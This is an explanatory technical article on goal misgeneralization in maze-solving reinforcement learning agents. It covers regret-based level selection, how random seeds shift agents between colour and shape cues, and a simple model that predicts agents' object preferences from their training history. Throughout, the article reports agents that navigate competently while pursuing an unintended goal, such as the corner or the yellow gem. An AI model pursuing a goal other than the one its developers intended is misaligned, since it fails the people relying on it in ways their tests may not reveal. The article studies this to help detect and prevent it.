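*Minimax expected regret* replaces the usual aim of a high average return. Training looks for the policy with the lowest average regret when each policy is judged on the mix of levels where its average regret is highest. By Theorem 2, any policy within ε of this minimum gets a true return within ε of the best possible in deployment, whatever the value of α in training.

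1. The policy can see which level it is in, so a single policy could act perfectly in every level. The lowest achievable worst-case regret is therefore 0.
2. A policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε under every mix of levels.
3. The deployment levels are one such mix. Regret on that mix is the shortfall from the best true return, so the shortfall is at most ε.

Writing Λ for a mix of levels, the whole argument is

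G^R(π; Λ_deploy) ≤ max_Λ G^R(π; Λ) ≤ 0 + ε.

The corner-seeking policy from the earlier example passed because its failures were too rare to affect an average. Here the adversary can choose a mix of only the levels where it fails, and the policy's regret of 0.98 far exceeds the tolerance. If the adversary's mix is only within δ of the worst one, the guarantee weakens to ε + δ.

The proof relies on two substantial assumptions. First, the adversary must be able to choose any level that the agent could meet in deployment, so a simulator that cannot move the cheese gives no protection in levels where the cheese has moved. Second, the reward must be correct in the rare levels. If a level contains a red line and a yellow gem, someone has to decide which one the agent should be rewarded for reaching before it can learn from that level.

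#### When the agent cannot see the whole level

If two levels look the same to the agent but require different actions, some regret is unavoidable and the first step of the proof fails. Appendix E of the paper by Abdel Sadek and colleagues changes the bound to ε + g, where g is the lowest achievable worst-case regret minus the lowest regret achievable on the deployment levels.

That term can make the guarantee worthless. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, show this with T-shaped mazes, where the reward is 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for failing, and ordinary mazes, where it is 0.9 or 0. If the agent cannot see which arm of the T holds the goal, the best it can do is guess, for an average return of 0 and a regret of 1. Its regret in an ordinary maze can never exceed 0.9, so an agent that fails every ordinary maze can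 still have the lowest possible worst-case regret. If deployment consists of ordinary mazes that the agent could solve perfectly, g is 1, and the bound allows the agent to fail all of them.

In practice, the adversary gets stuck on levels where no agent can reduce the regret further, and the agent stops improving elsewhere. Beukman and colleagues proposed a refined objective, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest could repair the bound. The problem does not arise in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' mazes, because the grid shows the entire level, but it would in CoinRun, where the camera moves.

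### What level selection achieved

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two existing algorithms that approximate the adversary. *Robust prioritized level replay* (PLR) keeps a store of 4,096 levels. In some rounds, it generates new levels, estimates the agent's regret in each and stores those with the highest estimates. In the others, it trains the agent on levels from the store. *ACCEL* does the same but also makes altered copies of the levels it has just used for training. In the main experiments, it made 12 small edits to each copy, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's start. The edits never moved the cheese out of the corner or off the dish, so they could produce a distinguishing level only from another distinguishing level.

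Both algorithms filled their stores with far more distinguishing levels than the generator supplied. In the corner maze, all versions trained agents to seek the cheese at α = 1%, where ordinary training failed, and some versions also succeeded at lower values. The most capable version, ACCEL with exact regret calculations, worked at every positive α the team tried, down to one level in 100,000.

Finding these levels roughly doubled the length of a run, from about 40 minutes to 80, with the number of steps used to update the agent held constant. In the dish maze at low α, even 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training helped less than 200 million steps with most of the selection methods.

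Exact regret can be computed only because a maze is simple enough for a program to find the shortest path to the cheese. The more practical estimate takes the highest return any version of the agent has achieved in a level and subtracts the current average. If the mouse has always gone to the corner and never reached the cheese in some level, its best and current returns are both 0. The estimated regret is then also 0 and doesn't lead the algorithm to keep the level, although the true regret may be 0.98. The estimate becomes useful only after the mouse has reached the cheese by chance. PLR with this estimate was the least robust combination overall, and ACCEL with it did worse than ordinary training in a harder task with keys and chests.

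Every method also needs a source for its first distinguishing levels. At α = 0 the generator produces none, so PLR and the standard version of ACCEL never encounter one. When the researchers let ACCEL's edits move the cheese at random, the edits supplied these levels, and ACCEL prevented goal misgeneralization even at α = 0.

A different adversary, which selected levels with the lowest return instead of the highest regret, failed. In the corner maze, the mouse could not reach the cheese in about 80% of the levels it stored, compared with about 18% of those from the ordinary corner generator. The agents got almost no reward to learn from and did badly even with the cheese in its usual place.

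### Success square by square

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested whether an agent partly follows the cheese everywhere or follows it fully in some places and ignores it in others, which an average return cannot show. They made 122 versions of one maze, with the same walls and starting square but the cheese on a different square each time, and coloured each square by the return an agent got when the cheese was there.

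As α rose, or as the selection method improved, the agents succeeded at a larger proportion of the squares. Some maps still had squares where the agent did badly, even though it fetched the cheese from many others. Each map comes from one agent in one layout, so the exact pattern may differ for other agents or layouts. But an agent can seek an object in one part of a maze and ignore it in another, and a conflict test that always puts the object in the same few places could miss this.

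## Colour or shape: the yellow line and a thousand retrained agents

The mazes that Abdel Sadek and colleagues built had no colours or shapes, so evidence on those cues has to come from agents that learn from pictures. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line. When they tested it with a red line and a yellow gem, it went to the gem 89% of the time. Ramanauskas and Şimşek later found faults in those mazes, rebuilt them and trained more than 1,000 agents, in groups that differed only in their seeds. Most agents in the first group still chose the gem over a red line, but many of the same agents chose a green line over the gem, which a simple preference for colour does not easily explain.

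### The 89% figure

Langosco and colleagues based the figure on 102 runs, which puts the true rate between about 82% and 94%. They excluded runs in which the red line blocked the way to the gem, but mention no matching exclusion for levels where the gem blocked the way to the line. In those levels even an agent looking for the line would have met the gem first, so keeping them probably raised the figure a little.

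The agent occasionally got stuck in a corner but otherwise navigated well, and agents trained with other seeds behaved the same way. The result was also not specific to lines and gems. In the 2021 version of the experiment, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow gem, then offered it a yellow star and a red gem. It almost always went to the star.

### Objects the agent could not see

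The game draws each maze at 512 by 512 pixels, but the agent receives a copy shrunk to 64 by 64. In the largest mazes, which have 25 squares on a side, each square is only two or three pixels wide in the agent's copy. Ramanauskas and Şimşek checked 100 randomly chosen levels and found that shrinking had completely removed the line from about half of them and the gem from about a fifth.

This alone would have favoured the gem. Suppose an agent has no preference, heads for whichever object it can see, and picks at random when it can see both or neither. With the line visible in 50% of levels and the gem in 80%, it would reach the gem first in

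0.5 + (0.8 − 0.5)/2 = 65%

of levels, whether or not the two objects tend to vanish together. So the 89% should be compared with something like 65%, not with 50%. The agent did favour the gem, but less strongly than the raw figure suggests.

Even when both objects survived, the test favoured colour over shape. Each object was between one and four coloured pixels in the agent's picture, and a single pixel can't show shape. An agent with a strong preference for lines would have had trouble acting on that preference.

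The missing lines also affected training, because the agent often had to reach a goal that did not appear in the picture. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that it may have learned a search rule for those levels, such as "follow the left wall". In a maze without loops, this rule eventually leads to every square. An agent using it in the test would touch whichever object it reached first, regardless of colour or shape.

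There were also smaller faults. The gem was a slightly different yellow from the line the agent had trained on, and the red line had a few yellow pixels.

### The rebuilt maze

Ramanauskas and Şimşek made four changes.

- Every maze has 5 by 5 squares and no padding around it. A square is then about 13 pixels wide in the agent's picture, enough to show the difference between a line and a gem.
- New lines and gems come in eight pure colours, with each colour channel at either 0 or 255. The yellow gem now has exactly the yellow of the training line.
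- The mazes have no dead ends, so an agent can always get to one object without crossing the other.
- Reaching either object ends the test episode, and the two objects give different rewards, so the program can record which one the agent reached.

Each training run also took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, mainly because the agents needed far less practice in small mazes. The first agent trained this way repeated the original result, reaching the yellow gem before the red line in 81% of levels.

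The researchers then trained 100 agents for 10 million steps each, changing only the seed, and tested every agent on the same 1,000 new levels. A capable agent reaches a goal in about 4 steps on average. Agents sometimes touch an object by accident, so a score of 80% counts as full preference. The standard error of a preference score over 1,000 levels is at most 1.6 percentage points, so large differences between agents come from what they learned rather than from luck in the test.

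### One gem, three lines

Given a choice between the yellow gem and the red line, most of the 100 agents strongly preferred the gem. Several had no preference, but both groups navigated as well as before.

The researchers then gave the same agents a green line instead of the red one. Many now went to the line while others still went to the gem, and nearly all remained capable. Two agents trained the same way, with no visible difference in skill, could have opposite preferences. When the line was blue, all the agents preferred the gem, but some took much longer to reach it.

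Neither simple rule accounts for this. Whatever the line's colour, an agent that goes to yellow things should always choose the gem, and an agent that goes to lines should always choose the line. If Langosco and colleagues had drawn their test line in green, agents trained from different seeds might well have chosen differently, and the experiment would not have become an example of agents preferring colour.

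### What each channel contains

Ramanauskas and Şimşek propose an explanation that starts from the three colour channels of the agent's picture. On a black background, each object appears in some channels but not the others.

| Object | Red channel | Green channel | Blue channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (training goal) | visible | visible | – |
| Yellow gem | visible | visible | – |
| Red line | visible | – | – |
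| Green line | – | visible | – |
| Blue line | – | – | visible |

During training, the yellow line appeared in both the red and green channels, so an agent could find it through either one. An agent that uses only the green channel can't detect the red line, so when choosing between the red line and the gem, it should go to the gem. When choosing between the green line and the gem, it detects both but should go to the line, because in the green channel the line is identical to the old goal, while the gem is equally bright but has the wrong shape.

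An agent that uses only the red channel should do the opposite. It detects both the red line and the gem, but it should choose the red line because that line looks exactly like its old goal in the red channel. It cannot detect the green line, so it should choose the gem over the green line.

Each agent follows the same rule in both tests, but the cue it appears to use changes. In the original test, the green-channel agent appears to follow colour and the red-channel agent appears to follow shape. In the test with the green line, this is reversed.

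Ramanauskas and Şimşek conclude that the misgeneralization happens mostly through colour, but shape must also be part of their explanation. An agent that went to anything bright in the green channel would have no preference between the green line and the gem, and would score about 50%. The channel determines which objects an agent can detect. If it can detect both equally well and still strongly prefers the line, the preference must come from the shape.

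### Removing the textures

The first 100 agents matched only half of these predictions. They disagreed over the green line, as expected if some used the green channel and others the red. But the agents using red should then have chosen the red line over the gem, whereas in the red-line test most agents went to the gem and the rest were mainly indifferent.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspected that the background textures affected the results. The maze game draws its levels over nine textures, whose colours are not spread evenly across the three channels. Suppose a texture has values of about 200 in the red channel and 80 in the green. A yellow line, at 255 in both, then differs from it by 55 in red and 175 in green. Training on such backgrounds would favour the green channel, and a red line would be hard to find in the test even for an agent that used the red channel.

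The textured results are also consistent with something closer to an ordinary preference for yellow, since an agent that requires the red and green channels to be bright together would choose the gem over either line.

To test the effect of the textures, the researchers trained 100 new agents on pure black backgrounds and tested them with 14 pairs of objects. The results for the red and green lines now looked much more alike, as they should if the channel explanation is right. The difference also disappeared in 100 other agents trained on grey backgrounds, though more of these agents lost capability.

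Giving agents a choice between a red line and a green line measures more directly which channel they use, since the lines have the same shape and each appears in only one channel. The agents trained on black backgrounds split roughly evenly between the two. Many had no strong preference, which suggests they used both channels. Agents that preferred the red line had lost some capability, while those that preferred the green line had not. The researchers think the colours of the walls or of the mouse might explain this difference.

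They then checked whether this measure predicted the result of the original test. If an agent prefers the green line to the red one because it uses the green channel, it should also prefer the yellow gem to the red line. Across the 100 agents, a linear fit between the two scores had an R² of 0.56 (a correlation of about 0.75), meaning that an agent's choice between the lines accounts for 56% of the variation in how strongly agents preferred the gem.

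That is good support for the channel explanation, with two reservations. First, sampling error is far too small to account for the other 44%, so the agents must differ in some other way, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek write that they had expected a more robust relationship. Second, the red line appears in both tests. An agent that responds weakly to red lines for any reason would tend to choose the green line in one test and the gem in the other, which would produce a correlation even if the agent did not rely on the green channel.

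### Agents that break the pattern

One of the agents trained on black backgrounds, which the researchers call Agent-8894 after its seed, prefers the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem. The first preference suggests that it uses the green channel. But the gem appears in that channel and the red line doesn't, so an agent using only that channel should prefer the gem to the red line. The researchers suggest that this agent learned to favour both green and the line shape, with a stronger preference for the shape. If they are right, at least one seed produced an agent that follows shape in roughly the sense a person would mean.

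The test with the blue line also hints that shape matters, because several agents lost capability in it, more than with textures. On a black background, an agent trained on the yellow line should detect only the gem in the channels it learned to use and go straight to it. Perhaps the gem alone did not look enough like a goal to the agents that lost capability.

A more serious difficulty comes from 100 agents that trained on a *red* line against black. Their goal appeared only in the red channel, so they had no choice of channel. They were then tested with a yellow line and a red gem. The yellow line is identical to the old goal in the red channel, so Ramanauskas and Şimşek expected the agents to choose it. Instead, roughly half pursued the line and half the gem. The researchers say they cannot explain this.

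When these agents had to choose between a red line and a blue or green one, they reached the red line first in more than 80% of levels. An agent that ignored the other line would sometimes touch it first by accident, and so would reach the red line first in only about 80% of levels. These agents therefore seem to have been avoiding the blue and green lines. The researchers wonder whether the agents mistook them for walls. If so, some agents might also avoid the yellow line, because it is bright in the green channel, and end up at the gem.

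An agent trained on a red line can learn "bright in red" or "bright in red and dark in green". Both rules find the goal in every training level, and the second would be useful if the walls or the mouse also show up in the red channel. An agent with the first rule would need to use shape to choose the yellow line over the gem, whereas an agent with the second would choose the gem. This would explain the split, but nobody has tested it. It would also mean that the researchers were wrong to count only the channels in which the goal appears, since a network can also use the absence of a signal.

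Agent-1983, from the same group, slightly preferred a blue line to a red gem, although its training had never rewarded it for reaching anything blue. It also went efficiently to the blue line when the alternative was a green line.

When both objects were invisible, a few of the agents trained on the yellow line still ran into one of them within 38 steps on average, compared with 96 for an agent moving at random. These agents evidently had some systematic way of searching the maze, so a fairly short episode does not prove that an agent recognised the object it reached.

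### Five hundred and twelve agents and a white line

After noticing these exceptions, Ramanauskas and Şimşek looked for more. They trained 512 agents to reach a white line on a black background. White is at full strength in all three colour channels, so agents could solve the task in more ways than with yellow. They tested every agent on 11 pairs of objects, with 1,000 levels for each pair, and searched the preference scores and episode lengths for unusual agents.

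Several of the agents they picked out behave as if they had settled on different combinations of channels.

- Agent-56 and Agent-3824 did not prefer the original white line to a yellow one. The two lines differ only in the blue channel, so these agents were apparently not using it.
- Agent-1278 strongly preferred blue lines and lost its way when the only choice was between a red and a green line, as one would expect of an agent that relies on blue.
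- Agent-410 preferred blue lines just as strongly but coped well with red and green ones. It seems to use the other channels when blue is empty.
- Agent-2505 had no colour preference and was highly capable in every test.
- Agent-9986 had no colour preference either, but was much less capable when the lines appeared in only one channel. It may depend on the combined brightness of several channels.

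All of these agents had learned the same task by the same procedure, but some of them ignored one of the image's three colour channels. A test with white lines alone would not have revealed this.

Other cases are harder to interpret. Agent-2875 did worse than a random walker when both lines were in single-channel colours, but was strongly drawn to purple, which combines red and blue. Agent-9510 lost much of its capability in mazes with two white lines. Both lines were identical to its training goal, but the agent had never seen more than one at a time. Perhaps it was drawn towards both lines at once.

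Agent-439 was the only one of the 512 agents that strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line and remained highly capable. The blue channel, which the gem has and the yellow line lacks, does not seem to explain this, because Agent-410 strongly favoured blue but did not share the preference. Hardly any agents gave up the familiar shape for the familiar colour when the test line kept two of its three original channels. They routinely did so when they were trained on a yellow line and tested with a red one, which kept one channel of two. Whether agents follow colour or shape therefore depends on how much of its original colour the line keeps.

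With 22 measurements for each of 512 agents, there are 11,264 numbers, and a search through that many will always find some extremes. Agent-6406, for example, slightly preferred cyan to yellow, yellow to purple and purple to cyan. These preferences were so close to 50% that the researchers attributed the cycle to statistical noise. A strong preference measured over 1,000 levels, like that of Agent-439, cannot be noise of this kind. The rate of such agents is much less certain. The researchers describe these outliers as on a scale of 1 in 500, but a single case among 512 is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 1 in 90 and 1 in 20,000.

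### How arbitrary is the choice?

Ramanauskas and Şimşek conclude that agents learn to detect the goal through a particular colour channel and that the choice of channel is arbitrary. They are right in the sense that the reward does not determine which channel an agent uses. On black backgrounds the yellow line is equally bright in the red and green channels, and changing the random seed was enough to switch an agent's preference from red lines to green lines.

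Agents are not necessarily equally likely to prefer each channel. With textured backgrounds the results were heavily skewed, and even on black the agents that preferred red were less capable. The seed seems to determine which channel an agent prefers when the channels are about equally useful in the image, but the walls, floor and mouse can make some channels more likely than others.

The evidence only partly supports the larger claim that the choice of channel explains the preference for colour over shape. Channel choice accounts for about half of the variation between agents trained on a yellow line, and it gave the wrong prediction for agents trained on a red one. The claim is also best supported in the rebuilt mazes. Their pure colours made the comparison fair, but they also made objects completely invisible in some channels, which maximises the channels' effect. In the original mazes,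 where the line was often missing, other causes may have mattered as much.

Other evidence suggests that networks have a more systematic bias towards colour. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained image classifiers on pictures in which several cues predicted the correct label equally well, then tested them on pictures in which the cues pointed to different labels. On simple drawn figures, every type of network they tried relied far more on colour than on shape, scale or orientation. If the choice between colour and shape were as arbitrary as the choice between red and green, some of these networks should have relied on shape instead.

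The two findings are compatible if networks tend to favour colour and the seed determines which part of the colour they use. But Brown and Young, who trained each of their agents with a single seed, found that shape usually outweighed colour in their mazes, so the bias does not hold in every setting.

When Scimeca and colleagues tested classifiers on photographs of faces, the networks relied most on ethnicity, then on gender and age. None of the three fully accounted for the scores, so the networks were apparently also using a cue that the researchers had not labelled. "Colour" and "shape" may be similarly poor labels for what a maze agent uses, because a channel is not exactly either one.

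### Equal scores, different agents

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) use the general term "underspecification" for this situation. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many different models that do equally well on held-out examples from the training domain. These models can behave very differently once conditions change, though people tend to treat them as interchangeable. The researchers trained 50 copies of an image classifier with different seeds. All scored close to 75.9% on the standard test images, but their scores varied much more on stress tests with altered or unusual pictures.

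The maze agents reach the yellow line equally well, so more testing on yellow lines would not separate the ones that use red from the ones that use green, but testing on a single green line does. They also show that variation between agents can affect which goal an agent pursues, not only how often it makes mistakes. Langosco and colleagues had already linked their results to underspecification, but they emphasised that their agents behaved consistently across seeds. That was a fair description of tests with a red line on textured backgrounds, and the disagreement between agents appeared only with a different test object.

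Ramanauskas and Şimşek ask whether some large AI models could be similar outliers, which nobody would notice because retraining such a model hundreds of times costs too much. As evidence, they cite an experiment in which 25 versions of the language model BERT differed only in their seeds, yet some versions stood out on a test of gender bias.

Results from a larger set of language models are less worrying. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 training runs, with ten seeds at each of five sizes up to 410 million parameters. Accuracy was similar across seeds except in two runs. Training error had jumped suddenly in both, so a developer could have spotted the problem without a special test. Gender-bias scores varied widely, but the researchers attribute this to unreliable tests rather than real differences between the models. That somewhat weakens the comparison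 with BERT.

Models with similar accuracy still behaved differently. Van der Wal and colleagues also measured how much models with different seeds agreed on the answers to multiple-choice questions, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. By the end of training, agreement was only about 0.5. These were ordinary test questions, so the experiment does not show how far the models would diverge in situations unlike their training.

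In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) tested such a situation with 278 small language models that differed only in their seeds. The models first learned facts about the relative positions of cities, and their final error rates all fell within 5% of one another. The models then trained on a new task about angles between cities, in which each question used cities only from the Americas or only from the rest of the world. On questions that mixed the two groups, the models' accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%. Only three models reached 40%, and 216 scored at or below the researchers' threshold for failing to generalise.

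Here too, rare seeds gave unusual results that did not show in the training score. Only two of the 27 models with the lowest initial error were among the 15 best on the mixed questions. A simple measurement of how the models represented the cities, taken before the second round of training, was a better guide. The top tenth of models on that measurement included seven of the 15. This gives some support to Ramanauskas and Şimşek's suggestion that developers might look for signs of outliers early in training, although the measurement still missed more than half of the best models.

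Yang and Park also separated the effects of the starting weights and the data order, both of which the seed controls. They took ten models and combined the starting weights of each with the data order of every other. A model's original score did not predict how well its starting weights would do with other data orders, or its data order with other starting weights. Success depended on the particular combination. In the maze experiments, the seed set the starting weights and the training levels, so it is unknown which of them made one agent use red and another green. Repeating the ten-by-ten design in the rebuilt mazes would take about 67 hours on one graphics processor.

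## Predicting preferences from training: twelve objects in an 8 by 8 maze

Ramanauskas and Şimşek kept the task the same and changed the seed. Brown and Young did the reverse, training 298 maze agents, each with a different training history. They then tried to predict from that history alone which of two unfamiliar objects an agent would go to, and could predict most of the agents' choices. Shape usually mattered more than colour, and early training goals affected what agents learned later.

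### Twelve goals and 276 pairs

Each maze is a new 8 by 8 grid in which every square has a 20% chance of being a wall. The generator discards mazes with open squares that the agent cannot reach. It then puts the agent and the goal on random open squares, so position is useless as a cue. The goal is a cross, diamond, plus or ring in black, red or blue, which makes twelve possible goals. The walls are also black. Each square is 16 pixels wide in the agent's picture, enough to show a coarse version of the shape.

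The agent earns 1 for reaching the goal and loses 0.1 for each step that doesn't reach it. Each training stage lasts 3 million steps of PPO, with the same goal throughout. Brown and Young call an agent's sequence of stages its training pipeline.

They first trained twelve single-stage agents, one for each goal. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained each copy on one of the four red or four black objects as a second goal. This produced 96 two-stage agents, bringing the total to 108. They left out blue second goals because they expected the results to mirror those for red, since red and blue each occupy one colour channel. Another 190 agents trained with distractors, some of which were green.

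For the tests, the researchers added green and two new shapes, a circle and a hollow diamond. No agent had been rewarded for reaching an object with any of these features. Four colours and six shapes make 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Every agent played 100 episodes with each pair, which came to more than 8 million episodes across all agents.

### One score for each object

Brown and Young summarised each agent's choices with Elo scores, the system that chess federations use to rate players. Each object gets a score V, and the probability that the agent reaches A before B depends only on the difference between their scores:

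P(A before B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400)).

A lead of 200 points corresponds to a probability of 76%, and a lead of 400 points to 91%. The outcome "neither" is also treated as an object, with its score fixed at 0. If an object has a negative score, the agent is more likely to run out of time than to reach it.

Scores of this kind can describe only some patterns of choice. Suppose an agent reaches A before B three times out of four, and B before C three times out of four. The odds are 3 to 1 in both cases, so the scores imply odds of 9 to 1, or a 90% chance, that it reaches A before C. No set of scores can describe an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Brown and Young call an agent's preferences coherent if a single set of scores describes them well.

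To test for coherence, they fitted each agent's scores on three quarters of its pairs and predicted the remaining quarter. The scores identified the favoured object in 89.73% of the held-out pairs, excluding near-ties in which the two objects' shares differed by less than 10 percentage points. The predicted shares were off by about 9 percentage points on average, partly because of sampling noise, as each pair had only 100 episodes.

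Coherence here describes the agent's choices, and simple rules can produce it. An agent that always went to the redder of two objects would be perfectly coherent.

### Shape usually outweighs colour

Brown and Young call each individual colour or shape a feature. To measure how strongly an agent favours a feature, they average the agent's Elo scores for all the objects that have that feature. The score for "red", for example, is the average over red objects of all six shapes.

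Among the twelve single-stage agents, shape usually influenced the choice of new objects more than colour did. The cross had the strongest effect of any feature, and black had the weakest. Agents trained on black goals relied on shape, which makes sense because the maze walls were also black, and an agent that went to anything black would run into them.

How strongly an agent preferred red objects depended on the shape of the red object it had been trained to reach. The agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, but the agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds.

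Training on one feature also changed how agents responded to features their goal did not have. Brown and Young call this feature confusion. Some of these changes made agents more likely to go to an object, and others made them less likely.

With one agent for each goal, each shape's average comes from only three agents and each colour's from four. That is enough to distinguish the cross from black, but small differences between features could be due to chance.

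### What happens to the first goal after a second

The two-stage agents kept preferences for features of their first goal after training on the second. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross learned to favour crosses, but it kept strong preferences for blue objects and for diamonds, although the second stage never rewarded it for reaching either. Across the two-stage agents, features that appeared only in the first goal scored much higher than they did in comparable agents whose first goal lacked them.

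Agents whose goals had covered more features also went to more kinds of object. Most objects still had negative scores, but the scores were less negative for agents whose two goals shared no feature.

Training on two goals that shared a feature had a different effect. Brown and Young took the agent trained on a red diamond and trained it further on a red cross. Its preference for red grew, while its preference for crosses stayed much weaker than that of an agent trained on the red cross alone. On average across the two-stage agents, preference for the shared feature grew, and preference for the second goal's new feature grew less than it would have if the goals had nothing in common.

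The training curves suggest why. When the goal changes, an agent's reward usually drops and then recovers quickly. In some pipelines it does not drop, because the new goal has a feature that the agent already seeks. An agent that already goes to red things will reach the red cross without recognising its shape. It then collects nearly all the available reward, so learning to respond to crosses would add little reward for PPO to reinforce.

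The order of the stages therefore also matters. When two goals shared a feature, agents often valued the cross much less if it came in the second goal than if it came in the first. When the goals shared no features, Brown and Young found no strong effect of order.

### Simulating training with ten numbers

To predict these preferences, Brown and Young use a method they call latent policy gradients, which simulates a much simpler learner than the real network. The learner has ten hidden ("latent") numbers, written w, in place of the network's 4.8 million parameters. It updates these numbers by following a policy gradient, as PPO does.

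Each object is a list φ of ten zeros and ones, one for each colour and shape, with a 1 for each feature the object has. The object's value is

v = φ · S w.

A value here is only a number that determines the probability of a choice. The matrix S, which Brown and Young call the saliency matrix, converts the ten hidden numbers into values for the ten features. An object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and its shape. If a maze contains objects a and b, the agent reaches a first with probability

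e^(v_a) / (e^(v_a) + e^(v_b) + 1),

where the 1 represents reaching neither.

The simulation then trains this learner on the same goals as the real agent, in the same order. With only the goal in the maze, let P be the probability of reaching it. The learner increases

J = P + τ h(P), with h(P) = −P log P − (1 − P) log(1 − P).

The function h is the entropy, which is largest when P is one half, so the second term keeps the learner from becoming completely certain. The gradient of J is

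(1 − τv) · P(1 − P) · Sᵀφ.

Only the last factor has a direction, so training on a given goal always moves w along the same line. The first factor shrinks to zero as v approaches 1/τ, so learning stops there. The best-fitting τ is 0.698, which gives a limit of v = 1.43. At that value, a simulated agent in a maze containing only its goal reaches the goal 81% of the time.

A distractor adds a second direction to the gradient, one that lowers the values of the distractor's features. If the goal is a red cross and the distractor is a red ring, then, ignoring feature confusion, training raises the value of the cross shape and lowers that of the ring shape. Both objects are red, so the two effects on the value of red partly cancel. The learner therefore relies more on shape, which distinguishes the goal from the distractor.

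To choose S, τ and a common starting value for w, Brown and Young ran the simulated training, predicted the real agents' choices, measured the error and adjusted these settings to reduce it. Only entries on and above the diagonal of S can be non-zero, which leaves 55 to adjust. Adding τ and the starting value gives 57 adjustable numbers for all 298 agents.

### Why old preferences survive

Many settings of w give a goal the value 1/τ. Together they form a hyperplane, which is a line if w has two numbers, a plane if it has three, and a flat surface of nine dimensions if it has ten. The gradient is perpendicular to this surface, so training moves w to the nearest point on it. Starting from w₀, that point is

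w = w₀ + [(1/τ − φ · S w₀) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] Sᵀφ.

The numerator is the value that the goal still lacks. Mathematicians call this kind of move a projection.

Suppose w contains only a value for red and a value for the cross shape, both starting at zero, and the goal is a red cross. The two values must add up to 1.43. An agent could have 1.43 for one and zero for the other, but the solution nearest the starting values gives each about 0.72.

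A second stage of training starts where the first ended and makes the smallest change that gives the new goal the required value. If diamonds no longer appear, this change doesn't remove an existing preference for them, so old preferences persist. If the new goal already has some value because of a shared feature, the numerator is smaller and the new feature gains less.

Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, derived the same kind of update for linear models that learn several tasks in sequence. Training on each task moves the model to the nearest solution of that task. If one setting of the weights solves every task, no step moves the model further from it, but the model can still get worse at earlier tasks. For two tasks learned once each, they found that this forgetting is worst when the angle between the tasks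 is intermediate.

The angle also explains when order matters in the mazes. Without feature confusion, the directions for two goals that share no features are at right angles. Moving towards one goal then does not change the value of the other, so order does not affect the result. With the fitted S, the directions for a blue diamond and a red cross are about 96 degrees apart, close to a right angle. The directions for a red diamond and a red cross are about 70 degrees apart, so each stage changes what the other has to add.

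### A red cross and a red diamond

The matrix SSᵀ measures how similar any two features are for the simulated learner. Its diagonal shows how strongly training on a feature changes the value of that feature. The other entries show how far training on one feature carries over to another. These are the entries for five of the ten features:

| | Red | Blue | Cross | Diamond | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
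| Red | 4.516 | −0.477 | −0.414 | 0.352 | 0.449 |
| Blue | −0.477 | 4.838 | −0.125 | 0.250 | 0.331 |
| Cross | −0.414 | −0.125 | 8.882 | −0.792 | −1.456 |
| Diamond | 0.352 | 0.250 | −0.792 | 3.500 | −1.178 |
| Ring | 0.449 | 0.331 | −1.456 | −1.178 | 6.141 |

The plus has a diagonal entry of 6.115, about the same as the ring, while black has only 1.585. The cross, ring and plus are all stronger than any colour, but red and blue are stronger than the diamond. Red and blue are close in strength, which supports the decision to leave out blue second goals. The entries for the circle and the hollow diamond are less informative because no agent trained on a goal with either shape.

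Some of the feature confusion seems to come from visual similarity. The largest positive entry between two shapes is 1.277, for the circle and the diamond. But visual similarity cannot explain all of it, because a plus is a cross turned by 45 degrees and the entry for that pair is −1.025.

If w starts at zero, training on a goal φ gives another object φ′ the value

v(φ′) = (1/τ) · (φ′ · SSᵀφ) / (φ · SSᵀφ).

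For two objects, φ′ · SSᵀφ is the sum of four table entries, one for each pairing of a feature of φ′ with a feature of φ. The following calculation is for an agent trained on a red cross.

- For the red cross with itself, the sum is 4.516 − 0.414 − 0.414 + 8.882 = 12.570.
- For a blue cross, it is −0.477 − 0.125 − 0.414 + 8.882 = 7.866, which gives a value of 1.433 × 7.866/12.570 = 0.90.
- For a red ring, it is 4.516 − 0.414 + 0.449 − 1.456 = 3.095, which gives 0.35.

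If the agent reaches one of the two test objects, the model predicts that it will be the blue cross about 63% of the time. The agent prefers the old shape to the old colour.

For an agent trained on a red diamond, the same calculation gives a red ring a value of 0.68 and a blue diamond 0.60, so it predicts a preference for colour over shape of only 52% to 48%.

These figures assume a starting value of zero, but the fitted value is −0.372. Brown and Young interpret the negative number as a slight initial tendency not to pursue any object, as one would expect of an untrained agent. The effect varies between objects because each feature's starting value also depends on S. A red ring starts at −2.03 and a blue cross at −1.19. With the fitted value included, the agent trained on a red cross chooses the blue cross 87% of the time. The agent trained on a red diamond now chooses the blue diamond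 over the red ring, 57% to 43%, so its narrow preference for colour becomes a narrow preference for shape.

The fitted model gives red and diamond shape almost the same average value for this agent, but the agent strongly preferred red objects to diamonds. Either the model underestimates colour in this case, or this training run produced an agent unusually sensitive to red.

The model does better at reproducing the effect of a second goal. The next table gives the values of three features after different pipelines, again starting from zero.

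| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.47 | 0.97 | −0.05 |
| Red diamond only | 0.80 | −0.20 | 0.63 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.07 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.03 | 0.82 | 0.40 |

After training on the red diamond, the red cross is worth 0.60. Training on the red cross then has to add only 0.83, and part of that goes to red, so the cross shape ends at 0.36 instead of 0.97. The diamond keeps nearly all its value. If the red cross comes first, the cross shape is still worth 0.82 at the end. The fitted starting value gives the same pattern. The cross shape is worth 1.63 after training on the red cross alone, 0.28 if the red cross comes second and 1.30 if it comes first.

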